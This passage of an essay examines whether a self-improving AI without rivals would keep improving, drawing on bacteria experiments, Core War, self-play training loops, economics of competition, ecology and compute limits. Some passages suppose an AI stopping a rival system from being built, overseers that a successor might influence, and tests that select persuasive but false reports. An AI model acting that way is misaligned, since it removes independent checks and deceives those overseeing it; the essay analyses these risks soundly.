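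Error correction can make exact copying extremely reliable, but Ellen questioned whether it also protects against more complex faults, such as a harmful program hidden inside a useful one. A file can match its approved version and still contain such a program. The commenter concluded that the dispute depends on whether an AI can predict or control its own future innovations indefinitely.

An essay published by Palladium in December 2023 goes further and argues that no singleton could remain united. Any large system needs specialised parts, and sometimes it has to build two alternatives to find out which works better. The parts then compete for space and resources, even if they agree about ultimate values. The essay claims that human groups tend to unite against outside resistance and fall back into factions when it ends. Without an external threat, the factions inside a singleton would each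 seek independence, and war between them would destroy any values that didn't help them win.

The comparison with human politics is weaker than it looks because people in a government ministry have careers, families and ambitions of their own, whereas two copies of an AI may have the same goals and no separate interests. The copies also might not control their own budgets. If a scheduler gives each component a fixed number of chip-hours, a component can't grow by doing well or by requesting more. Selection occurs inside a system only if its parts pass on their differences and receive more resources because of them.

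The essay's mathematical argument has a similar gap. It cites results by Kurt Gödel and others on the limits of what a formal system can prove about itself, and notes that researchers failed to design an agent with provably stable goals. These are good reasons to doubt that a system could fully prove its own stability, but they don't show that it would break apart, because it could also rely on tests, separate monitors and limits on what each component can do.

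A lone system could run several candidate versions of itself against each other and keep the best, which might restore much of the pace of improvement it lost when it no longer had rivals. But it would judge every candidate by its own standards. If its tests reward persuasive reports and ignore whether they are true, adding more candidates only makes it more likely to select one that writes persuasive but false reports. An independent competitor might expose that mistake by doing better work.

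### Error, wear and distance

*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, posted on LessWrong in April 2026, disputes a strong version of the orthogonality thesis, the idea that an AI of any intelligence could have almost any goal. It accepts that a brilliant AI devoted to making paper clips could exist. But that AI would have to translate "paper clip" into new terms each time its understanding of the world changed, and resist changes that made it more adaptable. In a contest, it might lose to systems that pursued intelligence and power more directly.

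The essay acknowledges that a system with a trivial goal might win and then prevent any further contest. It argues that such a system, a singleton, would still benefit from intelligence because it would have to repair itself, control its descendants and prepare for threats that it couldn't fully predict.

One reader suggested that staying a singleton might not be so hard, because the largest organised powers seem to have held a growing share of Earth's resources over time, and a stable singleton might exist before anyone expanded into space. The essay's author replied that Rome, the Aztec Empire and the British Empire had each dominated their own smaller worlds without escaping selection pressure. The British Empire, for example, was highly inventive and helped to start the Industrial Revolution, but it then stagnated and broke up, and its former parts kept competing.

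The Roman and British empires are poor evidence about a system without rivals. Rome fought Persia for centuries, and Britain competed with other European powers throughout its period of dominance. Both empires' rulers also died, and successors with other aims replaced them, while a machine could keep the same goals for as long as its storage lasted.

The more general point about physical dangers is sound, but it supports a weaker conclusion. If 5% of a system's chips fail each year, a system that can replace 6% a year survives just as well as one that can replace 60%. A lone system has to meet a minimum standard, which may rise when something unexpected happens, but it doesn't benefit from every further improvement as it might when competing with a closely matched rival. A system that makes paper clips could therefore keep that goal as long as it met the standard.

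Failure also has different consequences when there is only one system. Suppose a system has a 1% chance of destroying itself in any year, and so a 37% chance of surviving a century. With ten such systems, independent of each other, the chance that at least one survives the century is about 99%, and its design can then spread. If the only system destroys itself, no survivor can pass on a better design, so a lone system must anticipate fatal errors instead of relying on selection to remove them.

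### Time to check each change

Bostrom suggested "safety pacts" to stop an agent's basic preferences from changing as it acquired new abilities. Before modifying itself, the agent would give others the power to reverse the modification if they judged that the agent wouldn't have approved of the result. An upload could appoint a copy of itself as the overseer and give it a fixed period to decide. This resembles the backup scheme that Salib criticised, except that the unchanged copy decides whether to reverse the modification.

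An AI system without rivals can take longer to check its redesigns without losing resources to a faster competitor. Suppose one lineage redesigns itself every three months, and each redesign makes it 10% more capable. Another makes the same gains but spends nine extra months checking each redesign. After five years, the faster lineage is 6.7 times as capable as at the start and the careful one 1.6 times. If they shared compute in proportion to their capability, the careful lineage would have only 19%. Without a competitor, it would reach 6.7 times its original capability after 20 years.

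Taking longer to check each redesign could greatly reduce the danger of a change in goals. If each unchecked redesign has a 5% chance of damaging the AI's goals, the chance that they remain intact after 20 redesigns is 36%. If checking reduces the risk to 0.5% per redesign, that chance rises to 90%. The AI ends with the same capability either way, but with checking it is much more likely to use that capability as its first version intended.

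An overseer that is a copy of the old system shares its blind spots and may not understand a far more capable successor. Smaller changes are easier to check, though many of them can add up to a large one. The system would also need to protect its overseers from influence by the versions they judge.

Distance makes this harder, since the light delay between stars would rule out quick supervision. Bostrom proposed that a singleton should send out only colonists with a fundamental desire to obey its basic laws, including a law that their descendants must share that desire. He also proposed that the singleton should raise the standard of verification as technology improves, so that the probability of defection approaches zero, and postpone wide expansion until it can do this.

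However, the probability of defection has to fall fast enough. If it is 1 in 2 for the first generation, 1 in 3 for the next, 1 in 4 for the one after, and so on, it approaches zero. But the chance that nobody has defected after 99 generations is only 1 in 100, and it keeps falling towards zero. If the risks are instead 1 in 4, 1 in 9, 1 in 16 and so on, the chance that nobody has defected stays above one half. If each generation sent out more colonists, the risk would have to fall even faster.

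### A temporary lead

All these advantages of patience depend on rivals staying away. A company six months ahead of its nearest competitor will lose its lead if it spends nine months checking a new system, unless the competitor also slows down. It may therefore behave much as it would in a close race. Bostrom described a similar effect among competing powers, which might give up worthwhile but unproductive activities as soon as they foresaw being overtaken.

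The same reasoning applies to an AI that has no equal today but expects people to build one next year. It could use the time to modify itself more carefully, or it could stop the new system from being built. Stopping the new system might make the AI's lead permanent and give it as much time as it wanted to check itself later. But it would be acting before it had verified its own goals, and if they were wrong, there might be no independent system left to correct them.

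## What do experiments and markets show about improvement with and without rivals?

Every large AI developer has competitors, so nobody can observe what an AI system does over many years without competition. Studies of other things that improve provide better evidence. Biologists have kept bacteria for decades with no other species in the flask, computer scientists have varied the opponents and tasks that programs learn from, and economists have compared firms in more and less competitive markets.

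### Bacteria with no other species

In 1988, the biologist Richard Lenski started twelve populations of the gut bacterium *E. coli* from a single strain. Each day, researchers move 1% of every population into fresh liquid, where it regrows 100-fold, over about 6.6 generations, until the small supply of glucose runs out. They keep the conditions as constant as they can and freeze samples every 500 generations, so they can later revive them and have evolved bacteria compete with a reference strain, such as their ancestor. They measure fitness as the ratio of the two growth rates. The experiment has now passed 75,000 generations, according to *Bacterial evolution during human infection*.

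One might expect the bacteria to run out of improvements in such an unchanging place. An earlier study fitted two curves to the first 50,000 generations, where w is fitness relative to the ancestor and t is the number of generations:

- a hyperbola, w = 1 + 0.7007t ÷ (t + 4431), which can never exceed 1.70;
- a power law, w = (0.00515t + 1)^0.0950, which has no upper limit.

Under the power law, each doubling of the time eventually raises fitness by only about 7%. The curves stay close together at first and then separate:

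| Generations | Fitness on the hyperbola | Fitness on the power law |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 1.22 | 1.26 |
| 10,000 | 1.49 | 1.46 |
| 40,000 | 1.63 | 1.66 |
| 60,000 | 1.65 | 1.72 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.70 | 2.25 |

In *Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories*, Lenski, Wiser and colleagues (2015) then ran more than 1,100 new competitions to see which curve predicted the next 10,000 generations. Between generations 40,000 and 60,000, average fitness rose by 5.1%. The power law had predicted 3.9% and the hyperbola 1.3%. All nine populations they measured had gained fitness. They left out the other three because the standard test no longer worked on them, in one case because the bacteria had evolved to consume citrate, another ingredient of the liquid.

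The experiment excluded other species, but the bacteria in each flask always competed with one another for glucose, and a mutant that grew faster took more of it. Since these bacteria don't mix their genes through sex, two useful mutations that arise in different lineages can't easily combine, and one lineage may displace the other. Biologists call this clonal interference. *Correlated Allele Frequency Changes Reveal Clonal Structure and Selection* reports prominent patterns of it in nine of the twelve populations.

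Even without outside rivals, some populations have split into rival groups that have coexisted for more than 10,000 generations, each accumulating its own mutations. *Evolution and stability of complex microbial communities driven by trade-offs* describes two such types, one forming large colonies and the other small ones, that descended from the same founding strain and persisted together for thousands of generations.

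Internal competition also helps explain why progress slows. *What is adaptation by natural selection?* notes that a simple model produces the power law from clonal interference and from diminishing returns, where a useful mutation helps less in a bacterium that is already fit. *Phenotypic and molecular evolution across 10,000 generations in laboratory budding yeast populations* also finds widespread clonal interference and slowing gains in yeast, but questions whether stable coexistence is common.

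Diminishing returns don't explain all of the results. One of Lenski's populations had the lowest fitness of the nine, so it should have had the most room to improve, but it gained the least. Lenski and colleagues suggest that it got stuck among genotypes with fewer good changes available, much like a lineage in Harris's tree that takes a bad branch early on.

*The Origins of Specialization* reports that populations of bacteria living on glucose gained fitness in other environments more often than they lost it over the first 2,000 generations, even though they didn't need to grow on other nutrients. One evolved clone, tested on how well it could respire on different nutrients, showed 171 relative gains and 32 losses. Some unused functions did decay over longer periods. Leiby and Marx (2014), in *Metabolic Erosion Primarily Through Mutation Accumulation, and Not Tradeoffs, Drives Limited Evolution*,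 attribute this mainly to the accumulation by drift of mutations that neither help nor harm growth on glucose.

An AI system that repeatedly tests many copies of itself on one task, with a fixed compute budget, would be in a similar position to the bacteria. It might keep improving, but ever more slowly, while its untested abilities decay. But an AI can design changes on purpose and combine good changes from two copies, so clonal interference need not slow it down. The bacteria also can't do well by misleading a test, because growing faster in the flask directly gives them more descendants. And since every population had internal competition, the experiment can't show how a single line of successors would develop.

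### Programs that fight their predecessors

*Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) changed the opponents directly in Core War, a 1984 programming game in which small programs called warriors share a simulated computer's memory and try to make each other crash. The memory doesn't separate instructions from data, so a warrior can overwrite its opponent's code as well as its own.

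GPT-4.1 mini, an OpenAI language model, wrote and modified the warriors, and a simulator scored them. At every step of a battle, the surviving warriors divide a fixed number of points equally. If two warriors compete for a total of 2 points and one crashes the other halfway through, the winner gets 1.5 and the loser 0.5. A warrior therefore scores more by surviving and by eliminating its opponents early.

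In the first experiment, Kumar and colleagues took 294 warriors written by people and evolved a new warrior against each one over 1,000 steps, keeping the human-written warrior the same throughout. As a group, the evolved warriors could defeat or tie 96.3% of the human-written ones. But a single evolved warrior could defeat or tie only 27.9% on average, which suggests that each had adapted to the particular opponent it faced in training.

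In the second experiment, each new warrior fought the winners of earlier rounds. Kumar and colleagues ran it from 96 different starting warriors and tested the results on 317 human-written warriors that had not been used in training. The average share of these that a new warrior could defeat or tie with rose over the rounds, even when each new warrior had to beat only the previous winner. One of the best warriors, which they chose as an example, defeated or tied with 84.5% of the human-written ones.

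Programs can also form cycles, as in rock-paper-scissors, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Training against up to ten earlier winners, instead of just the latest, reduced these cycles by 77%. An AI system that tests a new version only against its immediate predecessor might similarly fail to notice that it has brought back weaknesses it removed several versions earlier.

Warriors from separate runs also came to perform more alike against human opponents, although their code remained as varied as before. This convergence was weak and appeared only in averages over many runs. According to the fitted curves, complete convergence would take an exponential number of rounds. Part of the slowdown within each run comes from the design, because each new opponent makes up a smaller share of the field as it grows, falling from a tenth when there are ten opponents to a hundredth when there are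 a hundred.

The two experiments don't fully isolate the effect of changing opponents, because later rounds started from the earlier winners. Their warriors had therefore benefited from more search as well as from more varied opponents. Within each round, the procedure sorted candidates by how many processes they started and how much memory they used, and compared each only with similar candidates. When Kumar and colleagues made all the candidates compete for a single place, performance fell, especially in later rounds, because the more intense competition eliminated variety that the search needed.

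These warriors resemble successive versions of a coding agent. Except for the starting warrior, every opponent was an earlier product of the same procedure, which a lone AI system could also use. But GPT-4.1 mini, which designed the warriors, didn't improve along with them. Core War also rewards warriors for destroying their rivals, whereas an agent that fixes software would learn little from fighting its predecessors unless they could set it harder problems.

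### Models that set their own problems

In self-play, a system supplies its own opponent or tasks. AlphaZero played against itself, and more recent methods let a language model write exercises and then learn from solving them.

In *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025), one model both proposes problems and solves them. It writes a short program and a question about it, such as what the program will print. The program is run in Python to find the answer, and the model then tries to work out the answer without running anything. The model gets no reward for proposing a problem that it always or never solves. Otherwise, the reward is 1 minus its success rate, so a problem it solves in two of eight attempts gets 0.75.

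The method raised the average maths and programming scores of three coding models, by 5.7 points for the 3-billion-parameter model, 10.2 for the 7-billion and 13.2 for the 14-billion. "Zero" refers to the training exercises, since the models had already learned from human text and code. A 7-billion-parameter coding model gained 15.2 points in mathematics, although it had practised only on programming tasks that it set itself.

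R-Zero, another method from 2025, works without Python. One copy of a model writes mathematical questions and another answers each one several times. The most common answer is treated as correct, and the questioner's reward is highest when about half the answers match it. In *Questioning the Questions*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran this loop for ten rounds on a model with 4 billion parameters. Its average score on seven mathematics tests rose from 46.2 to 49.1 by the third round, then fell to 34.6 by the tenth.

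Li and colleagues found that many of the questions had become impossible to answer properly, for example because they contradicted themselves or left out a condition. The share of valid questions fell from 76.5% in the first round to 39.5% in the fifth. R-Zero's filter made this worse because it kept questions on which the answers disagreed moderately, and answers also disagree when a question makes no sense. After filtering, only 27.6% of fifth-round questions were valid. The questions also became repetitive, as the five most common types grew from 17% to 69% of the training questions.

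To test whether invalid questions caused harm, Li and colleagues trained the model on two sets of 1,273 questions. Both sets included the same 766 valid questions. The other 507 were invalid in the original set and repaired in the second. The model scored 49.9 after training on the repaired set, compared with 46.5 for the original.

They then taught the solver to reject invalid questions and used a frozen copy of the base model to spot repeated ones. With these changes, the score reached its highest point, 51.9, in the tenth round. Performance still collapsed in the later rounds without the validity check, but declined only a little without the novelty check. The loop had outside help at the start, because GPT-5.6 Sol, a stronger OpenAI model, had labelled the examples that taught the solver to recognise invalid questions.

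Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, saw a similar pattern when they ran R-Zero for 15 rounds. Accuracy peaked in the fourth round and began to decline in the ninth. They trained a small language model on each round's questions and answers, then measured how much worse it predicted the next round's text. By the third round the difference had fallen to zero, which suggests that the system was still producing new text but there was little new to learn from it.

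An interpreter that runs code can prevent wrong answers from spreading, but it doesn't ensure that the problems are useful. In experiments on self-play with code, *Survive or Collapse* (2026) found that removing the filter on which problems entered training caused irreversible collapse under every reward design. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) argue that long runs level off because the model that sets the problems learns to earn rewards by making them needlessly complicated. They added a guide that scores each problem on how natural it is and how relevant to a set of unsolved target problems. With this guide, a 7-billion-parameter model proved more theorems after 200 rounds than a 671-billion-parameter model did in four attempts at each.

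Some loops keep improving for longer. *MM-Zero* (2026), which trains models to reason about images, reports that average accuracy was still rising in the fifth round, though five rounds would have been too few to show the full extent of R-Zero's collapse. In *Dr. Zero* (2026), however, models that learned to search for information peaked within about 50 training steps, and results after the second round depended on the model's size.

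Even when scores keep rising, the repeated rounds may not be responsible. Schröder (2026), in *The Frontier Must Grow*, had a model with 4 billion parameters write short programs in the language Lua and predict what they would print. The ones that it got wrong at least once in four attempts became training examples, with the correct answers supplied by a Lua interpreter. Each round retrained the original model on all the examples collected so far:

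| Training | Number of examples | Correct answers on a new exam |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 8.3% |
| After round 1 | 300 | 8.7% |
| After round 2 | 900 | 13.8% |
| After round 3 | 2,100 | 16.7% |
| One round only, all examples from the original model | 2,100 | 14.6% |

A single round with the same number of examples produced about three quarters of the gain. The remaining 2.1-point difference was too uncertain to show that improved models generate better problems. Results on the new exam also missed Schröder's preregistered success criteria, because the first round added almost nothing. The same loop produced no gain on larger programming tasks or with a 27-billion-parameter model.

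Self-play is the closest of these cases to self-modification, since the model produces the training that changes its own weights. However, people wrote the rules of each loop and decided when to stop it. These experiments also used fairly small models on tasks whose answers are easy to check. A system that redesigned its own training would have to decide what counts as a correct answer in areas where a code interpreter can't check answers.

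### Firms with and without competitors

In 1962, the economist Kenneth Arrow argued that a monopolist has less reason to innovate than a firm in a competitive market. Suppose a monopolist earns a profit of 100 and a better product would raise this to 150. It would gain only 50, because the new profit would mostly replace profit it already had. A newcomer with no existing profit would gain the full 150 if it took over the whole market with the same product. Economists call this the replacement effect.

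By contrast, Joseph Schumpeter had argued twenty years earlier that large firms with market power can pay for research out of their profits, and that the hope of a temporary monopoly makes that research worthwhile. If rivals could copy new products immediately, firms would not earn enough from them to cover the cost of development.

*Competition and Innovation* (Aghion, Bloom and colleagues, 2005) combines the two ideas in a model where the effect of competition depends on how far apart firms are in technology. Suppose, for example, that a firm with better technology than its rival earns 10 and the rival earns nothing. If their technology is equally good, each earns 4 when competition is weak and 1 when it is strong.

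| | Weak competition | Strong competition |
|---|---|---|
| Gain to an equal firm from taking the lead | 6 | 9 |
| Gain to a lagging firm from catching up | 4 | 1 |

Strong competition encourages evenly matched firms to innovate because they earn so little if they stay level. It discourages a firm that has fallen behind because catching up would bring almost no profit. As competition grows, innovation rises at first. But evenly matched firms then innovate so quickly that they don't stay level for long, and more industries end up with a leader and a discouraged laggard, so innovation falls. Aghion and colleagues found this inverted-U pattern in data on the American patents of British firms.

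The inverted U is central to Griffith and Van Reenen's survey of the research, *Product Market Competition, Creative Destruction and Innovation*, but it isn't a general law. In 2013, Aamir Hashmi found a mildly negative relationship between competition and innovation among American manufacturers, and models of this kind can produce other shapes under different parameters. Cause and effect are also hard to separate, because a successful innovation can drive out competitors. Patents are an imperfect measure of innovation too, since a firm may patent an idea it never uses or keep a valuable one secret.

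Arrow's argument applies most directly to an AI system that improves itself to obtain more compute. If the system already receives all the available compute, a better version can't increase its share, but a lineage with a tenth of the compute could gain the other nine tenths. The argument is much weaker for a system that values what it produces, such as the theorem prover, which benefits from a faster method with or without rivals.

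The contest between agents A, B and C also has no equivalent of the discouraged laggard, because A loses chip-hours whether or not it thinks trying is worthwhile. The inverted U describes the companies that pay for AI research better than it describes the programs they develop, because a company can decide that catching up isn't worth the money.

### Rivals, internal competition or a changing task?

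These cases combined the possible causes in different ways. In the table, training a single model doesn't count as internal competition, because no variants compete for its resources.

| Case | External rivals | Internal competition | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenski's bacteria | None | Yes | Constant | Continuing but slowing gains |
| Core War, fixed opponent | One human warrior | Yes | Constant | Specialised programs |
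| Core War, earlier winners | Only the starting warrior | Yes | Changes each round | More general programs |
| Absolute Zero | None | No | Changes, with answers from Python | Higher scores |
| R-Zero | None | No | Changes, with answers from the model | Gains, then collapse |

Improvement doesn't require external rivals. In Core War, competing against a single fixed rival produced narrower programs than competing against a series of opponents the system had made itself. The bacteria needed internal competition because they have no other way to keep useful random mutations, but Absolute Zero improved a single model without such competition.

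Of the ways to prolong improvement, changing the task has the strongest support, at least for AI systems. *SPACE* (2025) compares fixed and new examples fairly directly. With more training on the fixed set, the model's performance soon levelled off, and it never did as well as it did after one round on examples it had newly generated. But R-Zero's questions also changed every round, and its performance still collapsed. Like R-Zero, the loop that Li and colleagues repaired treated the most common answer as correct, but it kept its gains for ten rounds. In the tenth, the most common answer was right for about 55% of its valid questions, compared with 2% for R-Zero. New tasks therefore seem to prolong improvement as long as most of them make sense and the answers don't become too unreliable.

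An external rival exposes bad answers by doing better work, and it gives a company a reason to keep paying for improvements when its product is already profitable. An AI system without an external rival could get new tasks from its earlier versions and reliable answers from an interpreter, but only for the parts of its work that an interpreter can judge.

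## How do limits on compute and energy decide which modifications last?

Even if a reliable test shows that a change improves an AI system's work, the change may not be worth keeping, because the compute it uses could do more good elsewhere. Which of two changes is better can therefore depend on how much compute is available.

### How a budget changes the winner

Suppose a coding agent spends 1 chip-hour on each task and succeeds at 60% of them. Change X makes it work more thoroughly, which takes 2 chip-hours per task and raises the success rate to 63%. Change Y cuts some wasted work, so a task takes 0.8 chip-hours and the success rate stays at 60%.

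| | Chip-hours per task | Success rate | Successes with 1,000 chip-hours and plenty of tasks | Successes with 1,000 tasks and unlimited compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1 | 60% | 600 | 600 |
| Change X | 2 | 63% | 315 | 630 |
| Change Y | 0.8 | 60% | 750 | 600 |

X nearly halves the agent's output when compute is scarce, because it leaves the agent time for only 500 tasks. If compute is unlimited, X is the only change that helps, since there is no need to save chip-hours with Y.

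Many agents have a limited budget and a limited number of tasks. Their output is

successes = success rate × the smaller of (tasks available) and (budget ÷ chip-hours per task).

With 1,000 tasks, Y reaches its maximum of 600 successes at a budget of 800 chip-hours. X exceeds 600 successes only when the budget is above about 1,905 chip-hours.

The price of compute can have the same effect as a fixed budget. For every 100 tasks, X uses 100 more chip-hours than the baseline and adds 3 successes, so each extra success takes about 33 chip-hours, or about $67 at $2 per chip-hour. A company that earns $50 per success should reject X even if it can buy unlimited chips, while a company that earns $100 should adopt X once it has no other tasks waiting.

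The agent could also use X only on the tasks where it helps. If these are a tenth of all tasks and the agent can recognise them in advance, the average task takes only 1.1 chip-hours. But 1,000 chip-hours still yield 573 successes, fewer than the baseline.

The agent also uses compute to find Y. If the search takes 200 chip-hours and Y saves 0.2 chip-hours per task, Y will have saved as much compute as the search used after 1,000 tasks.

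| Total budget in chip-hours | Successes without a search | Successes after searching for Y |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 300 | 225 |
| 1,000 | 600 | 600 |
| 10,000 | 6,000 | 7,350 |

Searches can also fail. If only one in five finds a change as good as Y, finding one takes 1,000 chip-hours on average, and the agent must complete 5,000 tasks to save that much compute. If a company replaces its agent sooner, searching uses more compute than it saves, unless the next agent inherits Y. Under Omohundro's Resource Balance Principle, the agent should use another chip-hour for searching only if that adds at least as much value as using it for ordinary tasks.

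### The R* rule

Ecologists face a similar question when several species need the same scarce resource, such as nitrogen in the soil. The ecologist David Tilman proposed that the winner is the species that can live on the least of it. Each species has an R* (pronounced "R star"), the resource level at which its growth just balances its losses. *Species pool distributions along functional trade-offs shape plant productivity–diversity relationships* gives a simple version for plants:

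growth rate = f × R − m, and therefore R* = m ÷ f.

Here R is the resource level, f measures how well the species turns the resource into growth, and m is the rate at which it loses biomass. For example, a fast-growing species might have f = 0.10 and m = 0.20, while one that grows more slowly but loses less biomass might have f = 0.05 and m = 0.05. Their R* values are 2 and 1.

| Resource level | Daily growth of the fast species | Daily growth of the thrifty species |
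|---|---|---|
| 10 | 80% | 45% |
| 3 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 0% | 5% |
| 1 | −10% | 0% |

While the resource stays above 3, the fast species grows faster than the thrifty one. As both populations grow, they use up more of the resource. Below 2, the fast species shrinks, but the thrifty one keeps growing until the level falls to 1, where the fast species can't survive. Selection therefore shifts from favouring fast growth to favouring efficiency as the resource becomes scarce.

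Tests have mostly supported the rule. According to *Ecology and evolution of competitive trait variation in natural phytoplankton communities*, about 75% of the tests in one meta-analysis supported Tilman's theory, and 23 of 25 studies of phytoplankton (drifting algae) strongly supported it. The same measure can rank genotypes within a population. But most of the evidence comes from algae and grassland, according to *A practical guide to characterising ecological coexistence*, and *Mechanistic prediction of community composition across resource conditions and species richness* describes direct empirical studies as rare.

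For AI systems the rule is only an analogy, but it fits agents that have to pay for their own compute. If each success earns $1, the baseline agent, which needs 1.67 chip-hours per success, can afford at most 60 cents per chip-hour. An agent with X needs 3.17 chip-hours and can afford 31.5 cents, while an agent with Y needs only 1.33 and can afford 75 cents. Suppose the owner of the agent with Y keeps buying chips as long as they bring a profit. The price will then rise towards 75 cents, and the other two agents will lose money.

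Now suppose that new chips arrive so quickly that the price stays at 20 cents. All three agents make a profit, and their shares depend on how fast each can expand. If customers prefer the agent that fails least often, X could spread fastest despite its higher cost. That cost would then put X at a disadvantage when the supply of chips stopped growing.

More than one design can last when resources are scarce. In Tilman's theory, two species can coexist on two limiting resources if each has the lower R* for one of them and some further conditions hold. Similarly, an agent that uses little memory might last alongside one that uses little processing. Even more species can coexist where conditions vary from place to place or over time.

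### What Spiegelman's RNA lost

An experiment from the 1960s shows how much selection for fast growth can remove from a genome. Qβ is a virus that infects bacteria. Its RNA genome carries the instructions for the virus's protein coat and for part of the replicase, the enzyme that copies the RNA.

Mills, Peterson and Spiegelman (1967), in *An Extracellular Darwinian Experiment with a Self-Duplicating Nucleic Acid Molecule*, put this RNA in a test tube with ready-made replicase and the raw materials for new copies. The RNA no longer had to build a coat or infect anything. After 20 minutes they moved 8% of the liquid to a fresh tube, where the copying continued, and they made 74 such transfers in all. They shortened the interval in stages to 5 minutes to favour the molecules that finished copying first.

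The RNA could no longer produce infectious virus after the fourth transfer. By the 74th, it had lost 83% of its length and was taking up raw material 2.6 times as fast as the original RNA. Because each molecule was only 17% as long, new molecules appeared about 15 times as fast (2.6 ÷ 0.17). The shorter length alone would explain only a sixfold increase, so Mills and colleagues inferred that the RNA had also become better at interacting with the enzyme.

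Many retellings describe a larger reduction. In *Viruses and Evolution*, the RNA shrinks from 4,217 bases to 218, and in the essay *Technology will destroy human nature*, from 4,500 to 220. Both are losses of about 95%, but the molecular weight that Mills and colleagues reported for their final RNA corresponds to roughly 500 bases. These accounts probably mix in a shorter variant from later work.

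Scarcity did not cause these losses, because each transfer provided fresh raw materials. The short intervals favored fast copying over saving resources, as if the resource level in the table had stayed near 10. A function can therefore disappear even when resources are plentiful, if it slows copying and nothing in the environment requires it.

*Constructive Approaches for Understanding the Origin of Self-Replication and Evolution* explains that the final RNA molecule had lost all three of its genes but still had the sequence that the replicase recognises, which it needed to be copied in the test tube. Spiegelman's group also repeated the transfers with a little ethidium bromide, which partly blocks copying. After 25 rounds, the RNA had acquired three small mutations and was more resistant to the chemical.

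Programs can shrink in the same way. A reader of *Technology will destroy human nature* compared the RNA to Tierra, a simulated world of self-copying programs. Tierra's first program was carefully written but soon became much shorter, and it shrank further when parasites evolved.

### Testing uses compute too

Before an agent can keep a helpful change for the right reason, it has to find out that the change helps. Luck affects how many tasks a version completes, so the agent must try each version on many tasks. A standard formula for the number is

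tasks per version = 7.85 × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the true success rates of the two versions. The factor 7.85 gives the test a 5% chance of reporting a difference where none exists and an 80% chance of detecting a real one. For success rates around 50%, the formula gives:

| True difference in success rate | Tasks per version |
|---|---|
| 10 percentage points | about 390 |
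| 3 percentage points | about 4,400 |
| 1 percentage point | about 39,000 |

An effect a tenth as large takes a hundred times as many tasks to detect. Change X raises success from 60% to 63%, and detecting that improvement takes about 4,100 tasks per version. Each task takes 1 chip-hour with the old version and 2 with the new one, so the whole test takes about 12,400 chip-hours. An agent with a budget of 1,000 chip-hours can't run enough tasks to learn whether X works.

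Y's compute saving is much easier to detect. The agent can measure how much compute each task uses, and a few dozen tasks may be enough to reveal a 20% drop. But confirming that Y hasn't lowered the success rate by one percentage point would take almost 38,000 tasks per version, or about 68,000 chip-hours. When testing is limited, the agent is therefore more likely to keep changes that clearly save compute, including some that slightly lower the success rate.

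Suppose the agent tests every change on 390 tasks per version and keeps whichever version scores higher. A change that lowers the success rate by one point will score higher about 39% of the time. The agent improves on average if small helpful and harmful changes are equally common, but it gets worse if harmful ones are more than about 1.6 times as common. Requiring a statistically significant gain would reject nearly all the harmful changes, but also about 95% of the helpful ones. Changes this small mostly drift, because the test has so little influence on which of them survive.

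Genetics has a similar limit, the drift barrier. Natural selection can't reliably favour a mutation whose effect on fitness is much smaller than about 1 ÷ N, where N is the effective size of the population. A standard formula for organisms that reproduce without sex gives the chance that a mutation in one individual will eventually spread to everyone:

| Effect of the mutation on fitness | Chance in a population of 100 | Chance in a population of 10,000 |
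|---|---|---|
| 0.1% higher | 1.1% | 0.2% |
| None | 1.0% | 0.01% |
| 0.1% lower | 0.9% | Practically zero |

In the small population, the helpful mutation does only slightly better than the harmful one. In the large population, the helpful mutation is 20 times as likely to spread as a neutral one, and the harmful mutation has almost no chance of spreading. A trait stops improving when the remaining gains are too small for selection to act on.

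Testing on more tasks lets an agent select for modifications with smaller effects, much as a larger population lets natural selection act on smaller effects. But selecting for effects a tenth as big takes a hundred times as many tasks, compared with a population only ten times as large.

Testing both versions on the same tasks can take less compute, because it removes the luck of getting easy or hard ones. If their results differ on only 5% of the tasks, about 3,900 tasks are enough to detect a one-point gain. But an agent may succeed at a task on one attempt and fail on the next, which makes the results differ more often, so the test needs more tasks. A company with many customers can also save compute by comparing versions on work it has to do anyway.

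How much testing is worthwhile also depends on how often the agent will use the change. A one-percentage-point gain adds 10,000 successes over a million tasks, which may justify a large test, but only 100 over 10,000 tasks. So it can be worth testing for much smaller improvements in a widely used agent than in one that does a single short job.

### Landauer's bound and today's chips

Physics limits how little energy computation can use. In 1961, the IBM physicist Rolf Landauer showed that a computer must release a minimum amount of heat for every bit of information it erases. Quanta Magazine's *How Can AI Researchers Save Energy?* (2025) uses addition as an example. A computer that adds 2 and 2 and keeps only the answer loses information, because 1 and 3 would have given the same result. The minimum heat per erased bit is

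k × T × ln 2,

where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin) and T is the temperature in kelvins. At 300 K, slightly above room temperature, it is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

Current chips use far more energy. The energies in this table come from *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023). CMOS is the transistor technology in nearly all modern processors.

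| Operation | Energy in joules | Multiple of Landauer's bound for one bit |
|---|---|---|
| Switching a logic gate | 10⁻¹⁶ to 10⁻¹³ | 35,000 to 35 million |
| One calculation with 16-bit numbers | 1.5 × 10⁻¹³ | About 50 million |
| Reading one bit from main memory | 5 × 10⁻¹² | About 1.7 billion |

Comparing the energy used by a whole calculation with the minimum needed to erase one bit overstates the waste, because a calculation erases many bits. *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration, Part II* (2026) estimates that a typical logic gate uses about 100,000 times the theoretical minimum energy.

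Changes that reduce reads from main memory would probably save the most energy, because reading a 16-bit number takes as much energy as more than 500 calculations. Omohundro predicted that self-improving systems might keep their data compressed in main memory and unpack it in the cache, a small, fast memory close to the processor. If compression halved the number of bits, the system would save energy as long as unpacking each number took fewer than about 270 calculations. A change that sped up the arithmetic but read more data could easily increase energy use.

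Using lower-precision numbers can also save a lot of energy. NVIDIA's specifications for a 100-megawatt data centre with its Rubin chips imply a peak of 1.6 trillion calculations per joule with 16-bit numbers and 20 trillion with 4-bit numbers. In *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale*, Sharma (2026) assumes about 1 trillion for real AI workloads, because moving data, cooling and idle hardware reduce efficiency. An agent that switched its own model to 4-bit numbers might save most of its energy but make a few more mistakes, and it would need a large test to find out how many more.

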